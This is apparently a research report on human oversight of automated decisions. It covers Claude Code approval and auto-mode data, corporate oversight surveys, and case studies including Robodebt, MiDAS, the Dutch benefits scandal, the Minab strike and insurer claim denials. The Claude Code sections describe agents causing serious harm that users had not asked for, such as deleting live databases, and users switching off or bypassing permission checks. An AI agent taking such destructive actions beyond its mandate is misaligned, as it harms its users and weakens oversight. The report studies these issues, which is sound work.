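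People probably reject plans more readily than single commands because they can judge plans better. A plan is in ordinary language, the user knows what the work is for, and changing course is easy before the agent has started. Judging a single command requires technical knowledge and interrupts the user's other work. Programmers seem to still decide what to do but have handed over much of the decision about how to do it. They aren't necessarily catching bad plans, since users can also reject a sound plan after changing their minds.

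Many commands run without a permission request. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one standing rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules are narrow, but many allow any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Anthropic reports that 5% have rules allowing every command and 43% have rules of the Python kind, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. 62% of users had at some point switched off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about a particular kind of command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with requests switched off.

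The 62% includes people who switched off requests only once, for an afternoon. The 97% covers only the requests the agent still made, so it leaves out all actions that ran under a standing rule. Nobody can work out from these figures what share of all the agent's actions a person approved individually, though it must be well below 97%.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, with its automatic check, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same for most of its other apps. The change moves programmers who used to read every request from in the loop to on the loop, and it adds a check for those who had switched requests off. A count of people in auto mode would not show whether the new default had reduced human control or added an automatic check. Auto mode also suspends very broad standing rules, and it goes back to asking the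 user after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

Some firms have moved the human check to the end of the work. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, leaves agents running overnight, and its engineers review the finished code in the morning. Nobody is there to stop an action during the night, but a person still decides whether to use the result. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users at firms that adopted it submit about 25% more code changes. The keenest programmers may have adopted it first, which would explain part of the increase. Either way, their colleagues have more changes to review.

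At the payroll company Gusto, the automatic check has blocked something in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 3% refusal rate for people, which is measured per request. If each session contained 50 requests and a person had an independent 3% chance of refusing each one, 78% of sessions would include at least one refusal. People may therefore interrupt the agent much more often than the automatic check does, while stopping fewer of the commands that matter.

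Anthropic's Economic Index covers a wider range of work because it classifies conversations with the company's Claude chatbot. The share of conversations in which people delegated a whole task, rather than working through it with Claude, rose from 27% in December 2024 to 39% in August 2025. But people who delegate a task don't necessarily give up authority over decisions. Someone who asks for a complete cover letter, for example, can still decide not to send it. The share can also rise because new users have different habits, even if existing users don't change how they work.

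### Serious harm under each kind of approval

Anthropic also compared what went wrong under manual and automatic approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Overwriting a scratch file that the user can restore scores 0 for severity, and deleting rows from a live company database scores 7.

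Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those with automatic checking. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level that Anthropic tested. Under manual approval, a user who had not explicitly asked for the harm may still have clicked "yes" to the command that caused it.

Anthropic did not assign users to the two arrangements at random, so the difference may come partly from who chose each one and for what. Programmers who work on live company systems may have kept manual approval because an agent's mistake there can do serious damage, such as deleting a live database. Their sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both kinds of approval worked equally well. But automatic checking could look worse than it is if people turned it on for long tasks, which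 give an agent more chances to do damage.

The published harm rates cover only flagged sessions, so they also depend on how many sessions the safety system flags. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions of each kind, and 63 of each end in serious unintended harm. If the system flags 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the harm rate among flagged sessions is 6.3%. If it flags 2,625 automatic sessions, again including all 63, perhaps because they are longer and contain more that looks suspicious, the rate is 2.4%. These rates match the published percentages, although both arrangements are equally safe. If the system flagged fewer automatic sessions than manual ones, the true advantage of automatic checking would be larger than it appears.

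The comparison agrees with the trial, where people and the automatic check judged the same commands and differences between users could not have mattered. Together, they suggest that the automatic check likely prevents more serious harm than the average user's approval does, but they don't show by how much in practice. Anthropic could find out by randomly assigning new accounts one default or the other and counting serious harm per 1,000 sessions, including sessions its safety system had not flagged. Including sessions with no approval of either kind would also help, since a quarter of sessions began that way.

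### What large firms say they forbid

Most business surveys measure adoption, which reveals little about who makes the decisions. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. KPMG reports a figure of 62% for large American companies in the third quarter of 2026. It describes this as deployment in one place and as "building, testing, or deploying" in another, so a firm with one agent in a test environment might count.

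One of KPMG's questions is more relevant because it covers high-risk uses in which a firm does not let AI decide by itself. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology Q1 2026* (2026) put the share of technology firms that had identified such uses at 64%. Blake (2026), in *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice*, reports that the share later jumped from 22% to 67% in a single quarter, in results that KPMG released in October. Because the share had been almost as high earlier, the jump may not show a large return of human control.

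| KPMG's surveys in 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology firms that bar AI from deciding alone in some high-risk uses | 64% | 22% | 67% |
| Technology firms that deploy AI agents | 80% | 67% | 100% |
| Firms in all industries that bar AI from deciding alone in some high-risk uses | 43% | n/a | 49% |
| Firms in all industries that deploy AI agents | 54% | 53% | 62% |

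KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology Q2 2026* (2026) sampled only 100 technology leaders in the second quarter. With two random samples of that size, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 12 percentage points, so it can't account for a jump of 45. A change in who answered, or in how KPMG worded the question, is more likely than a real change in the firms' rules, because two-thirds of the firms would have had to have such prohibitions in the winter, most drop them by spring, and nearly all restore them by autumn. The deployment figures for the same firms fell and then rose similarly.

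In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q3 2025* (2025), the share of firms that barred agents from sensitive data without human oversight rose by 18 points in one quarter. The share that wanted agents from trusted suppliers rose by 19 points, and two other precautions rose by 16 and 17. Since a preference for trusted suppliers has little to do with oversight, respondents may just have selected more options that quarter.

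The results for all industries are steadier. The share with prohibitions was 43% in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q1 2026* (2026) and 49% two quarters later. With about 200 respondents each time, the six-point difference could easily be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that somewhat under half of large American firms say they have such a prohibition, with no clear trend. These figures don't show how many decisions the prohibitions cover, because a firm that bars AI from one use counts the same as a firm that bars it from fifty.

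KPMG also defines "human-in-the-loop" loosely, as an approach in which a person "validates outputs but does not oversee each agentic action or decision". In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q2 2026* (2026), 52% of 204 leaders chose it as a way to manage the risk of agents over the following six to twelve months. An agent handling a complaint might email the customer and issue a refund before anyone validates the final report. KPMG's definition would cover this case, even if the reviewer had only ten seconds per report, but by the stricter definition nobody was in the loop for either action.

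In the same survey, a third of leaders said their firms override AI outputs case by case, without formal criteria, and only 29% cited a difference between business judgement and the AI's recommendation as a reason to override. A shortage of human oversight skills was among the biggest obstacles to deploying agents for 43% of respondents and 67% of technology leaders. Many firms that rely on human review therefore doubt that they have enough people who can do it.

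Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, written for the technology news site VentureBeat, reports on another survey, of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% of respondents said their organisations let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August, 56% did. The figure combines current practice with plans, so the whole fall could come from firms postponing plans rather than putting people back into decisions. A drop of 19 points in a month also raises the same doubts about the sample as KPMG's results do.

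### How much managers say they value review

A survey of German firms addresses one of these weaknesses by randomly varying the question. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 firms to imagine a lasting need for more capacity. About half read about standardised work, such as maintaining data, and the rest about work that needs professional judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. Both groups then rated how important it would be for a person to critically review the AI's results, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very).

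The average was 4.32 for standardised work and about 0.15 higher for complex work. The scale stopped at 5, so the average for complex work could have been at most 0.68 higher. Complexity had more effect on managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, which was about 3.2 on another five-point scale for standardised work and 0.54 lower for complex work.

Managers rated review highly even for data maintenance, where the economic models suggest that a firm would often save money by dropping it. But the question attached no cost to review, so a manager could answer 5 and still allow only ten seconds for each case. A harder test would be to ask managers how many minutes of staff time they would pay for, or to compare their answers with what their reviewers do.

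Managers' hiring plans suggest that they do not expect to pay for much more oversight of AI. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced staff, partly to oversee AI. Instead, 24.9% of managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced people over the next two years, and only 10.1% expected it to increase. For beginners, 31.3% expected a reduction and 5.5% an increase. Most managers expected no effect on either group, and existing staff could do the reviewing. But if firms hire fewer beginners, they risk the missing junior loop that Catalini and colleagues describe.

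The sample includes about one in eight of the firms that received the questionnaire, and it overrepresents large firms relative to the German economy. The questionnaire went to chief executives, who can say what their firm values but may know little about how carefully employees read results after reviewing many in a day.

### Rules on paper

Firms describe their own controls differently depending on what they are asked. In KPMG's third-quarter survey, 73% of leaders were confident that they could manage AI risks at scale, up from 57% a quarter earlier. Yet only one company in five has a mature system for governing autonomous agents, according to a finding by the consultancy Deloitte cited in *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026). Blake also cites a report by the security company Delinea in which 99.7% of IT and security leaders said they had a formal policy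 on agents' access to data, though firms often did not enforce these policies with technical controls.

The Claude Code records show that practice can easily depart from a policy that nothing enforces. A firm may require a programmer to approve each command, and its managers may truthfully report that requirement in a survey, even though the programmer has given every Python program permission to run in advance. Gusto adopted auto mode because permission requests were tiring its engineers and pushing them to bypass the checks entirely. It is unknown how common such departures from policy are, because Anthropic's customers and the surveyed firms are different groups, and coding may produce unusually many permission requests.

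*Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, an article by People Managing People, quotes Kaan Esendemir, who builds AI systems for large companies. Esendemir says that when someone overrides a recommendation, the firm usually records the final outcome but not always the disagreement. Without that record, the firm knows who has the authority to decide but not whether that person has ever used it. The article suggests counting the overrides in three important workflows over six months. A count of zero would be a warning, though a higher count would not show whether people had overridden the right decisions.

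Firms with people on the loop also need to be able to stop the machine in time. Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) reports that most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause their use of AI if it went over its approved budget. They may be able to stop one dangerous agent much sooner than company-wide AI spending. But an agent can delete a database in seconds, so a supervisor who needs days to get it switched off cannot prevent that.

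## Case reports from governments

A company can often keep a failed system secret, but a government may have to hand its files to an inquiry, an auditor or a court. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) obtained more than 958,000 documents from Australia's federal government and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). From such evidence, investigators can establish who took people out of a decision, what they hoped to save, and how long they kept using the system after learning of its errors.

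### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the scheme popularly known as Robodebt from about July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The government wanted budget savings and expected the package that contained the scheme to save AUD 1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and senior officials knew what he wanted. These details come from the Royal Commission's findings, which Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement, quotes at length in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

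The department compared the income people had declared while on benefits with the income in their tax records. A mismatch can mean an overpayment, but the benefits depend on fortnightly income, so somebody has to find out what the person earned in each fortnight. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to do this. If they did not supply enough information, the system averaged their income over the period and treated the average as what they had earned each fortnight. The department could demand the money without any official establishing the real figures. The scheme covered benefits as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the financial regulator APRA. Some people would therefore have needed payslips that were five or more years old.

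Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, and recipients lose 50 cents of it for every dollar they earn above $100. A woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year. She correctly declares no income and receives $500 each time. Then she finds a job, leaves the benefit and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights, or $26,000 in all. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 a fortnight. On that income her benefit would have been

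$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50.

The system therefore concludes that she received $450 too much on 13 occasions and owes $5,850. In fact she owes nothing.

Suppose a man earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year but declared no income during the 13 fortnights he spent on the benefit. He really does owe $5,850. His tax record and declarations are identical to the woman's, so no calculation from those data can tell the two apart. Their payslips would show the difference, but under Robodebt officials did not have to ask employers for them.

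Averaging gives the right answer when pay is steady all year. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady pay is unlikely for people who don't work standard full-time hours. This is especially true of students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Whiteford warned about the method in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

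The errors came to light early. In numerous successful appeals, a tribunal rejected averaging as the basis for a debt. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but ran for almost three more years.

The department knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services raised concerns that averaging might be unlawful, and in February 2015 officials told Morrison that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. The Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

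Later, officials and ministers resisted correction. Alan Tudge, who became Minister for Human Services in 2016, used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called an abuse of power. The Ombudsman investigated, but the Commission found that deception involving the Department of Social Services had shaped the resulting report. The tribunal's rulings helped only the people who had appealed. The Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance rulings and that the agency bring them to senior officials' attention.

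Robodebt's calculation was simple enough for anyone who could divide by 26 to check. It was simpler than the short lists of rules that Rudin recommends in place of opaque models, and it involved no learning from data. The opacity came from the institution, and Burrell would class it as secrecy. The people who received the debts could not see how the department had calculated them, and even ministers in Cabinet could not have realised from the proposal alone that it relied on averaging. Even a simple rule has to be explained to the people it affects. The Commission recommended that departments explain on their websites, in plain language, how they use automated decisions, and make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also wanted a public body to audit such systems.

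In total, the government asserted unlawful debts of at least AUD 1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and collected about AUD 751 million from 381,000 of them. When the department recalculated the debts from real figures, it found that some of these people did owe money, but averaging had given it no lawful basis for the original demands. Beach also refers to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt, and the new settlement covers psychiatric illness in those close to them.

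A class action led to a first settlement of about AUD 112 million in 2021. The judge who approved it spoke of a "shameful chapter" in public administration, as The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) reported. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of them new to the claimants, who used them to allege that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to pay up to AUD 548.5 million more, and the Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026. The allegation will not be tested at trial because the parties settled.

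Of the new money, AUD 475 million is for compensation, less AUD 35 million for the company that funded the litigation. People who had money taken from them can generally accept AUD 1,750 without further proof, and people who had no money taken can receive AUD 1,000 if they show a loss. Anyone with a larger loss can ask for an individual assessment. About 125,000 people have registered, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. That is fewer than a third of the people who received unlawful debts. The Australian Department of Social Services expects payments to start before the end of 2026, according to *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

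The Deniliquin Pastoral Times' *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at more than AUD 2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the two settlements (about AUD 660 million), the AUD 751 million the government collected and the AUD 1.01 billion in debts it never collected. If the total was calculated this way, most of it is money the government had no right to demand by the method it used. The government also paid to run the scheme for four years. However the total was calculated, the scheme did not deliver the saving that had justified it.

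### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In 2011 Michigan's Auditor General found that the state's unemployment office had failed to catch overpayments and fraud during the Great Recession, at an estimated cost of $260 million (Michigan Public, *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office*, 2011). In October 2013 the office began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a $47 million computer system that decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud.

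MiDAS ran for nearly two years without active human oversight, and many of its fraud findings took effect without human review. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press pointed to a major fault in how the system imported data. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, MiDAS therefore often found fraud without all the information it needed. Michigan had removed the people who might have caught such errors, as call workers did at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline. A data fault there also produced wrong scores, but the workers could open the original records and caught many of the errors.

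The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, may not apply to all of its fraud cases. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state had reviewed only some of them. The Associated Press (2017) reports that the 93% applies to cases the computer system had decided. A state audit found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But appeals are a skewed sample, because people who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal.

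A later review found a lower error rate. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) reported that staff were working through about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. Of the cases reviewed that year, they had confirmed 52.5% and reversed 47.5%, so the state had wrongly accused people of fraud in nearly half of them.

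The errors lasted partly because the agency's letters were poor. The auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people adequate notice, so they could not appeal in time. An agency that relies on appeals to find its mistakes will find fewer of them if its letters are bad. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that innocent people meanwhile faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. In autumn 2015 the agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings. Someone wrongly accused in 2013 could still have been waiting in the spring of 2017 for the agency to reverse the decision.

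### Risk scores and Dutch parents

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, people remained involved at every stage. The Tax Administration, which paid parents an allowance towards childcare, could not examine every application, so it used a risk classification model, trained on earlier applications, to choose which ones a civil servant would check. Officials still decided what to do in each case they checked, but the model had taken over the choice of whom to suspect.

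In 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee found that the tax office had emphasized efficiency and fraud prevention so heavily that it gave little or no consideration to individual circumstances (NL Times, 2020). A civil servant looked at each file but was therefore poorly placed to treat an innocent mistake as innocent. The tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to pay back thousands of euros.

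The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as others to be singled out for checks and similar measures, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). Dutch News (2020) reported that the tax office admitted screening 11,000 people more strictly because they had dual nationality. The model also selected people with low incomes more often, according to DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud*.

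A learned model can widen such a difference. Suppose two groups of 10,000 parents both make mistakes in 5% of applications, and officials check 10% of the first group and 20% of the second. They will find 50 mistakes in the first group and 100 in the second. A model that counts every unchecked application as correct will learn that the second group is twice as risky, and will flag even more of that group for checks. Any agency that trains a model on its own past checks runs this risk unless it also checks some people at random. A fixed rule such as Robodebt's averaging can be just as unfair, but it does not change in response to its own results.

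The scandal became public in 2018, after years of wrongful accusations. The 2020 committee held ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges partly responsible, according to Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The tax office had given politicians limited information. The tax office stopped using the model after a critical report by the consultancy KPMG, and in January 2021 Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair. A second inquiry concluded that the same thing could happen again unless officials fundamentally changed how they viewed people's constitutional rights, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

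When repaying victims of the benefits scandal, the Dutch Ministry of Finance also paid €30,000 or more each to at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims, despite warnings from officials, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). These payments total at least €600 million. If the ministry paid without close checks, it spared genuine victims some delay, but at a cost to taxpayers.

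Risk scoring can still be useful, and some of the best evidence for it comes from the same tax office. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Data-driven selection of tax returns by the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration* (2019) examined a fairly simple model that selected VAT refunds for inspection. The model raised the share of checked returns that contained errors from 17% to 34% and brought in about €60 million a year. Per 1,000 checks, inspectors examined 660 correct returns instead of 830. The consequences of selection also matter. A tax inspector who finds a mistake in a VAT return corrects it, whereas parents who had made a mistake on a form could face an accusation of fraud and financial ruin.

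### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military wanted speed from its Maven Smart System, which it bought from the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and proposes which unit should strike a target and how, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Briefly's *The Pentagon Is Using Palantir AI to Bomb Thousands of Targets* quotes the military's position that AI does in seconds what used to take hours or days, while humans always make the final decisions.

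The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On the first day, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while other counts range from about 150 to 175.

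Press reports broadly agree that the strike began with an old mistake in the files. The US had classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility, and it later became a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, which reported that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that had no link to the official target database. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

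The reports differ on what AI contributed. In March, officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, according to *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* (Gizmodo). The sources for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) also blamed people. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who listed outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI among the causes, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the site as a target.

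These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People made the original error and failed to correct the record. A system that turns records into recommendations within seconds could then have passed the error on, and officers who trusted it would have had less reason to check again.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up target lists.

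The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings, which lawmakers demanded in July, but it had not done so by late November. The public therefore does not know what Maven displayed about the building, whether the person who approved the strike saw a warning, or how long anyone spent on the decision. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human made the final call. Even if he is right, outsiders cannot tell without those facts whether the review was more than nominal. Hudson points out that the Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March, while the investigation was still under way.

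Speed is valuable against a missile launcher that may move within the hour, but the building in Minab had been a school for years. If re-checking a fixed target took an analyst two hours, 50 analysts could have re-checked 1,000 such targets in one 40-hour week before the war, without slowing any urgent decisions. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. The same mistake could lead them to rush decisions about targets they had plenty of time to check.

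### How many errors people made before

Governments appoint inquiries such as Royal Commissions after a benefits system has failed, so the reports show how failures happen but not how often. The inquiries also seldom measure how well people did the job before it was automated, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm automation caused.

People also made serious errors. Michigan's losses of $260 million came to light before MiDAS existed, and Dutch VAT checks found half as many errors before the risk model was introduced. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner without any AI, killing 290 people. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) lists two later US strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them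 children. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thinks AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors, and that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

A fair comparison between officials and a machine needs both the error rate and the number of decisions. Suppose officials investigate 20,000 benefit cases a year and get 10% wrong, while a machine handles 400,000 and gets 4% wrong. The machine is more accurate, but its errors affect 16,000 people a year, compared with 2,000 for the officials. Whether the extra cases are worth investigating depends on how much money they recover and how badly each error harms the person affected.

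The errors may also fall on different people. Michigan has about 10 million residents, so the $260 million the office lost before MiDAS comes to roughly $26 each. A false fraud finding could cost one unemployed person a thousand times as much. A state that compared only total costs could count the change as an improvement, even though it had moved the cost from taxpayers to the people least able to bear it.

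An agency can measure much of this before it takes people out of its decisions. Michigan could have had MiDAS and its staff decide the same cases for a few months, with experienced reviewers settling the disagreements and re-checking a random sample of the rest. This would have given separate error rates for MiDAS and the staff. The reviewers would have found a problem as large as Michigan's quickly, because even at the lower error rate of 47.5%, a random sample of 20 MiDAS fraud findings would have contained nine or ten wrong ones on average.

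## Case reports from companies and markets

Most of what outsiders know about a company's automated decisions comes from reporters, lawsuits, regulators and the company itself. Each source requires a different kind of caution. A lawsuit begins with allegations that no court has tested, and a company replying to a newspaper chooses what to leave out.

### Health insurers that save money by refusing

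When a health insurer refuses a claim, it keeps the money. If the refusal is wrong, the patient or doctor bears the loss unless someone appeals. That loss is the kind of externality that firms neglect in economic models.

Cigna, a large American insurer, uses a system called PxDx to compare the procedure on a claim with the diagnoses for which Cigna covers it. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, one of its doctors signs the refusal. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, the refusals would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time. A later ProPublica article, reposted by the doctors' group PNHP, says Cigna allowed four minutes for an ordinary request for advance approval, and that some of its doctors complained they couldn't do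 a good job even in that time.

In Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, a Cigna spokesperson says this description mischaracterises the process, which the spokesperson says speeds up payment for routine, low-cost screenings. Cigna also told ProPublica that the system does not prevent patients from receiving care. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, was unconvinced: "They were paying all these claims before. Then they weren't."

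If the 1.2-second figure is right, the review was nominal, because nobody can open a medical record in that time. Most of the refusals may still have been right. If the only question is whether a diagnosis is on a list, a computer can answer it and a doctor adds little. A doctor can help when the clinic has entered the wrong code or the patient's history justifies an unusual test, but has to read the file to find that out.

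Patients who sued in California in July 2023 allege that Cigna rejected hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination that state law requires, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna called the suit baseless and said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, according to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed but found that none of the six plaintiffs had properly stated a claim for denied benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025).

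The judge also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Patients can't see which system produced a refusal, so Cigna holds most of the evidence about who was affected. One *Joint Stipulation* (2026) from August leaves two named plaintiffs in the case. Another *Joint Stipulation* from the same month records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and that its witnesses would testify once for both this case and a second PxDx suit in Connecticut. Neither document suggests that a court is close to deciding whether the reviews were lawful.

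### A forecast that UnitedHealth says denies nobody

In November 2023, members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the US government's health insurance for older people, sued the company. They allege that it used a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage. The tool uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long someone will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital.

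According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve a stay but not deny one. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors. The company says that these doctors decide by Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict, and that coordinators use its forecast to plan for the patient's discharge and help set the date of the next review.

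Even on that account, the forecast could affect who loses coverage. Suppose two patients need 30 days, reviews after the first are weekly, and each review carries a 10% risk of a wrong denial. A patient with a forecast of 16 days has reviews on days 16 and 23, and a 19% risk of losing coverage too early. A patient with a forecast of 28 days has one review and a 10% risk. The Dutch tax office's risk model had a similar role: it selected people for officials to check, and the officials made the decision. UnitedHealth says that coordinators have the final say over the schedule.

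The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This does not show that nH Predict caused the increase, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures. The court has not decided whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

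Most of the original claims failed because federal law overrides them. The remaining claims rely on a promise in the insurer's documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court therefore ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about how the tool works, whether it was meant to replace doctors, what savings the company expected and how it rewarded staff, but did not order it to hand over the source code or data. The judge evidently thought that people can find out who made a decision without explaining the model. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the company must also identify the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class.

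The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members paid for a review by professionals, did not get it, and so overpaid for their insurance. On this unusual theory, UnitedHealth would owe money even to people whose denials were medically correct. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator.

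In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set December 2027 as the trial-ready date, and the September order invited both sides to propose later deadlines. Some of the denials in dispute date from 2022.

### Medicare pays contractors to find waste

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely required approval before treatment. In January 2026 it began a six-state pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR). Doctors in those states must request approval for more than a dozen procedures or face a review before Medicare pays. Private companies do the reviews, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, encouraged them to use AI. CMS justifies the pilot with an estimate that waste accounts for 25% of health spending.

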